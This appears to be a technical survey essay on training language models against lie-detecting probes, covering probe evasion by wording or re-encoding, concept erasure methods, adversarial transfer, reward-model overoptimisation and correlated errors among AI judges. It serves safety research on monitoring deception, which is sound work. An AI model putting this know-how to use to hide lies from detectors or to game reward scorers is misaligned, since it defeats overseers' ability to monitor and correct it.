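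The measurement works only if the second detector's errors are unrelated to A's. After the same push, C's total falls from 1.6 to 0.19. If the developer used C instead of B, they would estimate the concept-level share at 94%, because the method counts any error that A and C share as part of the concept.

The mixture also depends on what the rest of the training rewards. If lying earns the assistant a reward and later layers need the first number to lie well, lowering that number reduces the reward, but lowering the second does not. Training may then end at the pure exploit, (2, −2, 0, 0), even though each push from the detector affects both numbers. A concept-level change usually takes more coordination, because the layers that write the concept and those that read it have to change together.

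If a detector has no errors to exploit, the remaining ways to lower its score are for the model to stop lying, which is what the developer wants, or to change how it encodes lying. Improving a detector therefore rules out easy exploits but may make a concept-level change more likely in runs where the model keeps lying.

A commenter on Neel Nanda's 2026 LessWrong post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* guesses that passing a gradient through a probe will mostly defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning will generalise to more probes. The example suggests that the first half of this guess depends on the probe. Pushing against A also takes B below the threshold, because most of A's weight lies along u. If A were mostly error, or if the rest of the loss kept the first number fixed, B would be largely unaffected.

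### Evasion by wording alone

In the cases so far, training changed the activation for a given text, but the assistant may instead switch to different wording. Suppose a blunt denial has activation (2, 0, 0, 0) in the original model, and a long, businesslike denial has activation (2, −2, 0, 0). If training makes the assistant prefer the businesslike version, A's average total falls from 1.6 to 0.4. The model has then exploited A's error without changing how it encodes either text.

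Wong and colleagues call this semantic evasion, and they call a drop caused by changed activations representation evasion. Representation evasion is broader than concept-level change because it includes moves to both (2, −2, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0, 1.5). Finding it therefore shows that activations have changed, but not whether they changed along u or along the probe's error.

In every run where Wong and colleagues used a probe penalty, the model first learned to cheat through wording, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become dominant. Examining only the final model would not reveal this order. By the end of training against their standard probe, it scored the same text 0.24 lower on average from the trained model's activations. When they dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, the activations no longer shifted, but the model still learned to cheat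 through wording, so wording alone can be enough to defeat a probe.

When a frozen copy of the original model scores the text, the trained model can lower its score only by changing what it writes. Fel and colleagues found that this scoring method kept one model's activations close to the original's, with their average size within 3%. With extended training, however, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harmfulness but were not useful.

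A change of wording can also lower the reading along u. Instead of denying the incident, the assistant might tell the CFO only that app usage is up 12%. This is true but misleading, and the original model might represent it at (0.5, 0, 0, 0), closer to honest answers than to lies. A, B and C would then all give it 0.4. The score would be low because the model's concept of lying barely covers this form of deception, not because a detector made an error or the model's encoding of lying changed. B's failure on a new answer is therefore evidence of a concept-level change only if the same answer would have scored higher on the original model's activations.

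## Removing a concept from a representation

Researchers studying bias and privacy faced an earlier form of the question about lie detectors. A company that screens job applications may not want its software to use an applicant's race or gender. Leaving both out of the data doesn't help much, because the applicant's writing contains clues to them. The researchers therefore trained the encoder, the part of a network that turns text into a vector, until a classifier could no longer predict the attribute from that vector. They then had to find out whether the attribute was gone or whether a different classifier could still predict it.

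### A fresh classifier after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on tweets. One small classifier used the encoder's vector to predict a tweet's sentiment. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the same vector. The adversary minimised its own loss, L_race, while the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimised

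L_sentiment − λ · L_race

so the encoder gained whenever the adversary did worse. This is detector pressure with a gradient, like a probe penalty, except that the adversary keeps learning throughout.

The data contained equal numbers of tweets from each group, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. During training the adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. The new classifier reached 56.0%. They repeated the test with other attributes and with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

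| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored close to 50% in all four cases, so its accuracy was almost useless for measuring how much of the attribute remained. For gender, adversarial training had removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points above chance.

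Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, since fresh classifiers could also recover the attributes from the tweets used in the adversarial training. Rare words may explain part of it. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets for which fresh classifiers consistently got the writer's race right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they did no better than chance. The encoder may have seen those words too rarely to learn to remove the information they carry about race. Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task.

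*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the mention task. The original experiments had tested the fresh classifier on a held-out part of the same data sample. The classifier did poorly on new samples from the same source and on other kinds of text, which suggests that it relied on correlations peculiar to the original sample. It is less clear that this applies to the sentiment task, where Elazar and Goldberg had also reported 59.7% accuracy for race on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. Still, a developer who refits a lie detector after training should test it on newly collected cases, because a detector can beat chance on a held-out part of its own dataset without detecting the concept.

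### Word vectors with the gender direction removed

A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, and similar words have vectors that are close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by how far its vector lies along the direction from "she" to "he". To remove the bias, they set this component to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors that concentrate gender in the last number, which users can drop. Both methods did very well by the original measure.

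Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, selected the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors, trained a nonlinear classifier on the debiased vectors for 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier recovered gender with 88.88% accuracy from Bolukbasi's vectors (98.25% before debiasing) and 96.53% accuracy from Zhao's (98.65% before debiasing).

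The debiasing methods had changed how other words relate to "he" and "she" but hardly changed how those other words relate to one another. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using gender labels, the clusters matched the words' original gender bias for 92.5% of the words with Bolukbasi's vectors and 85.6% with Zhao's.

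The she-to-he direction works like a linear probe with fixed weights. Bolukbasi's method set that probe's score to zero by construction, but a different classifier lost less than ten points of accuracy.

### Deleting one direction after another

If one direction isn't enough, the obvious next step is to delete more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, automated this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated fitting and deleting that Elazar and colleagues then used for amnesic probing. Each new classifier sees vectors that have no component along the earlier directions, so all the directions are at right angles to one another. With w₁ to wₙ for the classifiers' weights, each scaled to length 1, the whole procedure therefore reduces to a single projection:

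h′ = h − (w₁·h)w₁ − (w₂·h)w₂ − … − (wₙ·h)wₙ

When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of removing learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. But a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. One nonlinear detector can therefore fail on activations where another works well.

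INLP often needs many rounds because its classifiers don't point straight from one class average to the other. Suppose lies have an average activation of (2, 1) and honest answers have one of (0, 0). If the first probe uses only the first number, deleting its direction moves the average lie to (0, 1), which a second probe can still separate from (0, 0). Deleting the second number as well removes everything. *Mean projection* instead deletes the direction between the two averages, here (2, 1). This moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step and preserves the direction at right angles to the deleted one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to the other relations between words.

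### When no linear probe can beat a guess

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why matching the averages is enough: **no linear predictor beats a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation.** The theorem has several conditions:

- The predictor computes b + Wh, a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant.
- The loss is convex in that output, as cross-entropy and squared error are. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several outputs is never more than their average loss.
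- Every class has a nonzero probability, and the activations have a finite average.
- "Beats" refers to the expected loss over the whole distribution of cases.

Suppose first that lies and honest answers have the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output on each class is its output for that class's average activation, so its average output is the same for both. Because the loss is convex, replacing every output with this average cannot increase the average loss on either class. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant predictor that always gives this output.

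Now suppose the averages differ, and start a probe at the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero. If a share q of the cases are lies, and the average activations are μ_L for lies and μ_H for honest answers, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

q(1 − q)(μ_H − μ_L)

This isn't zero, so a small weight in the direction of μ_L − μ_H makes the loss lower than that of any constant guess.

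The theorem does not rule out separating the classes with a nonlinear rule, as a one-dimensional example shows. Class one consists of the points +2 and −2, and class two of +1 and −1, all equally likely. Both classes have a mean of 0. A constant guess of 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. A linear probe with a weight of 0.5 does well on +2 but badly on −2, and its average loss is 0.769. Any other nonzero weight also does worse than the constant guess. But squaring the points gives 4 for class one and 1 for class two, so the rule "x² > 2.5" separates the classes perfectly.

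For lie detectors, the theorem describes exactly when all linear probes fail together. When the average activations for lies and honest answers coincide, w·μ_L equals w·μ_H for every w, so any linear probe gives lies and honest answers the same average score, regardless of who built the probe, what data they used or how large its error was. A held-out probe fails, and so does a linear probe refit to the new activations. If lying can still be read by other means, the change is re-encoding.

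"Fail" here applies only to convex losses, and a detector's true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate isn't one. In the example, the linear rule "x > 1.5" still catches half of class one with no false positives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 either. If class one sits at 1, 1 and −2 and class two sits at 0, the averages are equal, but ranking by x gives an AUROC of 0.67. A probe fitted by minimising cross-entropy would never produce this ranking, because its best weight is zero. A developer who chooses the threshold or the weights in some other way might still catch some lies.

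Belrose and colleagues derived a method, also called LEACE, from the theorem. Of all linear edits (plus a constant shift) that make the class averages equal, it changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that covary with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that when the activations already vary equally in all directions, LEACE is the same as a common way of steering generative models, which deletes the component along a concept's direction. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing the most common one.

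LEACE does so little damage that Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of a language model, starting with the first and refitting at each one. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relied on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. It might have recovered some of this information nonlinearly, but not enough to predict as well as before.

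### Damage to other features

Kumar and colleagues argue that removal based on probes can delete information other than the target concept. They tested this on classifiers that didn't use the concept, so a good removal method should leave them unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the concept correlated with the task in the data given to INLP, repeated rounds of deletion reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

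Stopping the removal early can make a classifier depend on a concept it didn't use before. In an artificial dataset where the task and the concept agreed in 80% of cases, Kumar and colleagues examined the classifier at the point where its accuracy began to drop. Changing only the concept in a sentence moved the predicted probability by about 25%, because the partial removal had mixed the task and concept features.

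They also proved that adversarial training can leave the concept in place. In their simplified setting, the adversary is equally accurate on two encoders, one that has dropped the concept and one that has kept some of it and separates the main task's classes by a wider margin. Training can therefore select the second encoder, and the adversary's accuracy won't show that the concept remains. The proof assumes fixed features with a linear layer on top and certain correlations among the borderline examples. The experiments didn't impose these assumptions, and on two Twitter datasets, adversarial training didn't significantly reduce the classifiers' dependence on race or gender.

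Later methods address part of this objection. LEACE uses averages instead of a trained probe, so a few borderline examples can't skew the direction it deletes. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Kumar and colleagues had also proved that repeated projections shrink the vectors, eventually to zero. In response, *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a version of repeated projection that uses the gradients of nonlinear probes and doesn't reduce the number of dimensions.

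LEACE can't avoid the problem when the concept and the task really are correlated, though. He and colleagues proved that if they are, an encoder whose class averages coincide must either lose the linear signal for the task or still carry linear information about the concept *within* the task's categories. Here is an example with lying as the concept and topic as the task. Three quarters of lies concern finance, compared with one quarter of honest answers, and one number in the activation has these values:

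| | Finance | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2 | 0 |
| Lie | 1 | −1 |

Lies average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, and honest answers average 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5. A linear probe fitted to all the data learns nothing from this number, but a probe fitted only to finance questions separates lies from honest answers perfectly. If linear detectors fail on a mixed test set, a developer should therefore refit them topic by topic before concluding that no linear information remains.

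He and colleagues observed this when they applied LEACE to representations of 19,237 chest X-rays to remove the presence of a chest tube, which correlates strongly with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. A classifier given only the edited vectors identified chest tubes less well than is possible from the diagnosis alone. But the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE instead matches the averages within each diagnosis, but allows the overall averages to differ.

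### Removing what nonlinear classifiers can read

The square works in the one-dimensional example because classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Stopping every possible classifier requires the whole distribution of activations to be the same for both classes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) defines perfect removal this way and also requires the new representation to keep as much information about the original as possible. It proves that a representation meets both requirements if it is independent of the concept and the original can be recovered exactly from it together with the concept's value.

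Both conditions are easy to meet in the example. If we keep only the sign of each point, both classes become an even mix of + and −, so no classifier can tell them apart. Anyone who knows the class can still recover the original point, since "class one, +" can only be +2. In a real model, no one knows in advance which function to use in place of the sign.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Their method gradually removes the representation's dependence on the concept and tracks how much useful information is lost. Less was lost with more capable models, whose representations separate different attributes better.

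Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution is feasible. In the worst case, a network could effectively encrypt a concept so that no practical classifier could decode it. If they are right, a developer can't conclude that a concept is gone just because every available nonlinear probe fails to find it. The developer would need another argument, such as that the model's behaviour no longer depends on the concept.

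### Encoders that keep training

INLP and LEACE edit the vectors produced by an already trained encoder. A model being trained against a detector can still adapt to whatever its developer deletes or penalises. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained with LEACE applied would evade it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, address a simpler way around deletion. If the deletion stays fixed while the encoder trains, the encoder can move the attribute into directions the deletion doesn't cover. They therefore refit LEACE every five passes through the data and add a penalty from adversaries, one of them nonlinear. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to detect smiling and the attribute to hide was gender. A freshly trained nonlinear classifier recovered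 gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable from the smiling label alone.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier recovered gender only 2.1 points more often from the same network without any privacy mechanism, so there was little to remove. A score below what the task label alone allows also doesn't rule out leakage within the task's categories, as He and colleagues' X-ray results show.

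An encoder that predicts smiles doesn't need hidden information about gender. Elazar and Goldberg likewise balanced their main datasets so that race, gender and age didn't help with the task, and whatever the encoder kept of them was a by-product. But if training rewards undetected lies, the smartphone assistant has to distinguish the incidents it denies from those it reports somewhere in its activations, and it gets more reward if the detector can't detect the difference. Such a model would probably retain more of the concept than these encoders did, possibly in a form that is harder to find.

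Elazar and Goldberg came closest to testing a concept that the model needs when they used a dataset in which race correlated with sentiment, so that information about race helped the encoder do its task. They trained and tested the fresh classifiers on balanced data so that the classifiers couldn't use sentiment as a stand-in for race. With a single standard adversary, recovery of race was 60.6%, compared with 56.0% when the encoder's training data was balanced. With larger adversaries, it was between 63.8% and 69.4%. Information about race was useful to the encoder, but none of the encoder's behaviour depended on keeping race hidden, so the experiment can't show how thoroughly training would disguise a concept that a model needs in order to lie.

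## Why separately trained classifiers share weaknesses

In the four-coordinate example, detectors A and C fail together because their teams used the same training data. Two teams can also make the same error without sharing data. Suppose each team collects its own examples of lies told by the smartphone assistant, and in both collections the lies sound more reassuring than the honest answers. A reassuring tone then helps predict lying, so both detectors give it some weight. If training leads the assistant to lie in a flat tone, both detectors' scores fall, even though the assistant may still represent its answer as a lie just as before.

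Tone is a predictive but unintended feature, and detectors trained on similar examples will probably learn it, whichever team builds them. Other errors come from quirks of one dataset, such as a batch of honest answers mislabelled as lies, and only detectors trained on that dataset will share them. Errors can also come from the underlying model. If its activations at layer 15 hardly differ between half-truths and truths, every probe on that layer will confuse them, whatever examples it was trained on. Real detectors often share all three sources of error, so separating them requires experiments that vary one at a time.

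### Altered images that fool many classifiers

Much of the early work on shared weaknesses used image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to cause an error, such as a photograph of a dog that looks unchanged to a person but that a classifier labels a cat. These examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one classifier also fools others, even ones with a different architecture or a separate training sample. No one retrains the classifiers in between, so transfer must come from a weakness they already shared, not from a change in how they represent dogs.

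Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the weakness comes from real patterns in the data. Training favours anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. With y as the correct label (+1 or −1), they call a feature f useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst small change δ to the picture:

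E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ears and tails are presumably robust features for recognizing a cat. A faint texture might predict "cat" just as well, but a change too small to notice could reverse that prediction.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection.

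| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from visible features will label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. This classifier got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned a good deal from the invisible alterations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

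If such fragile features explain transfer, architectures that learn more from the relabelled pictures should also be easier to fool with pictures altered for the original classifier. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern, though in only five architectures. A rival explanation is that the relabelled pictures let the new classifier copy the old one. In the discussion of *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, they reply that the new classifier can't have copied the old one's weights, because the experiment works across architectures, and that copying the old one's features is what they propose.

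### Altered images that fool only one

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples don't contain such features. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they fooled one classifier while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still recognised them. These pictures fooled their target about 99% of the time. Under two limits on the size of the change, they fooled a freshly trained classifier in the same way only 0.8% and 1.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% and 82.5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

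Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving each label to the next class. Classifiers trained on ordinary adversarial examples got 23.7% and 33.2% of normal photographs right under the two limits, while those trained on the non-transferring examples got 2.5% and 2.8%, well below chance. The latter had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels, so they put most normal photographs in the next class.

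Errors peculiar to one classifier might come from fitting wrong labels in its training data. In an artificial task, Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 all-black or all-white images with a little pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule could classify these images correctly even after every pixel was changed by 0.9. The network also fitted the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its classification of almost every test image.

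Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had not claimed that all adversarial examples exploit useful features, and they pointed out that examples without such features also failed to transfer, as their account predicts. The two sets of experiments fit the distinction between a shared artefact, which ordinary adversarial examples often exploit, and a detector-specific exploit like Nakkiran's.

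Nakkiran had to design the search to prevent transfer. When a search targeted one classifier and ignored the others, a new classifier shared the weaknesses it found more than half the time. Training against a single lie detector likewise does nothing to keep a second detector's score from changing, so a developer shouldn't assume that an exploit will be specific to the detector used in training. The transfer rates probably don't apply to lie detectors, since these image classifiers had the same architecture and training data.

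Researchers still dispute whether the fragile features are real. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even initially sceptical commentators replicated and extended the relabelling results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a feature must be useful across different ways of training a network. For a developer, the practical question is whether new data would remove the weakness. New data should help if lies sound reassuring only because of how one team wrote its examples, but if lies really do tend to sound reassuring, a detector trained on new examples will rely on tone too.

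### Features that overlap inside a network

Similar data can also produce similar weaknesses through the way networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The second term, interference, is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together.

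Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to compress evidence about several classes into a smaller set of numbers. When evidence for each class appeared independently, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and attacks on one network transferred to another 5% of the time. When the evidence appeared in correlated pairs, the rate was 33%. When one overall pattern governed which classes appeared together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. In these experiments, networks trained on the same kind of data shared most of their weaknesses only when patterns in the data largely determined how the features were arranged.

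In networks with as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This shows that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but not that it is the only cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that it may be the main one. They think the relabelled pictures teach a new classifier something because the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features. In a real image network, they found signs of less superposition in versions trained to resist attacks, but they could not vary superposition directly to test its effect.

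Interference is one way probes on the same model could share an error even if their training data have nothing in common. For example, if the model's direction for formal tone points slightly against its direction for lying, formal wording lowers the reading for lying at that layer. Every linear probe that follows the lying direction then scores lower, unless its training examples taught it to correct for tone. If the model's later layers correct for tone, the model can still use the concept of lying while the probes miss it.

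### Training against one scorer and measuring with another

Reward models are a closer parallel to detectors that a model is trained against. A reward model is a classifier that scores a language model's answers, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to get higher scores, just as training against a detector pushes a model toward lower ones.

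Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a learned scorer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer, in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small scorer and measured the result with the gold scorer.

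The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small scorer's own score kept climbing. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-n), the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, it peaks at d = 2 and all of the improvement is gone by d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). Larger scorers and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier.

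Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small scorer had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the scorer keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the scorer can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus normally distributed noise with a third of the variance of true quality, about three quarters of any gain in score would be real, and more optimisation would still help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall with direct methods, which use no separate reward model.

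When the gold score falls, the language model must be exploiting an error that the gold scorer doesn't have. But the experiment defines the gold scorer as correct, so it can't reveal errors that both scorers share. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between real reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to practice. If both scorers reward length, for example, the second scorer's score can keep rising while people like the answers less.

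### How much pretraining contributes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the effect of the underlying model from that of the data used to fit the reward model. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model. The copies differed only in random seed, which set each one's initial weights and sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, using different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task and model size.

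The reward models looked interchangeable on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They diverged once Eisenstein and colleagues used them to pick the best of 64 summaries:

| | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two scorers pick the same summary | 43.3% | 26.2% |
| Share of the gain in score that a second scorer confirms | 89% | 76% |
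| Win rate when averaging five scorers | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The second row is calculated from the average scores. The scorer used for selection gave an unselected summary 0.673 and the selected one 2.881, a gain of 2.21. The gain was 1.96 (89% as large) when measured by scorers with the same pretraining, and 1.68 (76%) when measured by scorers with different pretraining. Only the pretraining seed differs between the two columns, so the gap of 13 percentage points reflects errors from sharing one pretrained model. Errors caused by the preference data appear in both columns.

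The win rate is the share of posts for which a larger T5 model, trained on the same preference data as the scorers, preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model. A single scorer reached 85.3%, so averaging helped, especially when the scorers had different pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge that had not been trained on that data, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning lowered the win rate. This suggests that an evaluator trained on the same data as the scorers can miss some of their errors.

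Even scorers with different pretraining shared errors. A chat assistant trained against an ensemble of them gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. A summarization model trained for quality wrote summaries twice as long as before, while one trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every scorer in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the scorers extrapolated in the same wrong direction on outputs far from their training data.

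Using models from different companies may not prevent shared weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of evaluators from four model families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The model still learned to exploit the reward, apparently with strategies that worked across evaluators. This suggests that the evaluators share unintended features, although models from different companies also learn from overlapping text.

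Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically what averaging can achieve. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. For J judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 4, a single judge's error has a variance of 5. Averaging five judges reduces the variance to 1.8, but adding more judges can never reduce it below 1. Disagreement between the judges depends only on u, so they can agree closely and all be wrong.

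Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, their scores match what accurate judges would give if long answers really were one point better. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality, and that measure has to be good. When researchers compare every judge with the same noisy measure, its mistakes look like an error that all the judges share.

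### How often language models make the same mistake

Developers often use language models as judges, so it matters how similar the models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

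Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find what predicted this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rose by 5 points on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 on the smaller one, where sharing a company added only 2.2. More accurate models may therefore share more of their remaining mistakes, even when different companies build them.

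Flawed questions could explain part of the effect of accuracy. When the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and the comparison will count it as a shared error. The fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from such questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same confident wrong answers, along with shared misconceptions and biases from pretraining. It used only 46 questions, six of which all four models got wrong.

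Wrong reference answers probably don't fully explain why models make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unknown quantities and found that errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, averaging 30 answers from different models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent answers. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error that the models shared on each question by only 5.3%.

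Other studies also find shared errors but provide less evidence about their cause. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three tasks, respectively. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item per task, but some items may have been hard for every judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable because when an unlikely event happens, all well-informed forecasters err in the same direction.

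The format of a test can also create patterns that have little to do with knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended mostly on one small Llama model. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions.

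When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. This may be the most relevant result for safety monitoring. The effect was especially large for models from the same company. However, the evidence on related models is mixed, since the study of quantity estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones. Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but a developer still has to check the judge against cases where the right answer is known.

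## Tests that could separate the mechanisms

Before training the smartphone assistant against detector A, the developer should save a copy of the original model, build several more detectors that won't be used in training, and store the original model's answers to a fixed set of questions. If A's scores then fall, the developer can compare the trained assistant with the original in five ways to tell an exploit from a concept-level change.

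### Is the assistant still lying?

These comparisons explain why a detector gives lies low scores, so the developer first has to know which answers are lies. Scores can also fall because training made the model more honest. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against continuously updated probes raised a Qwen model's honesty from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere.

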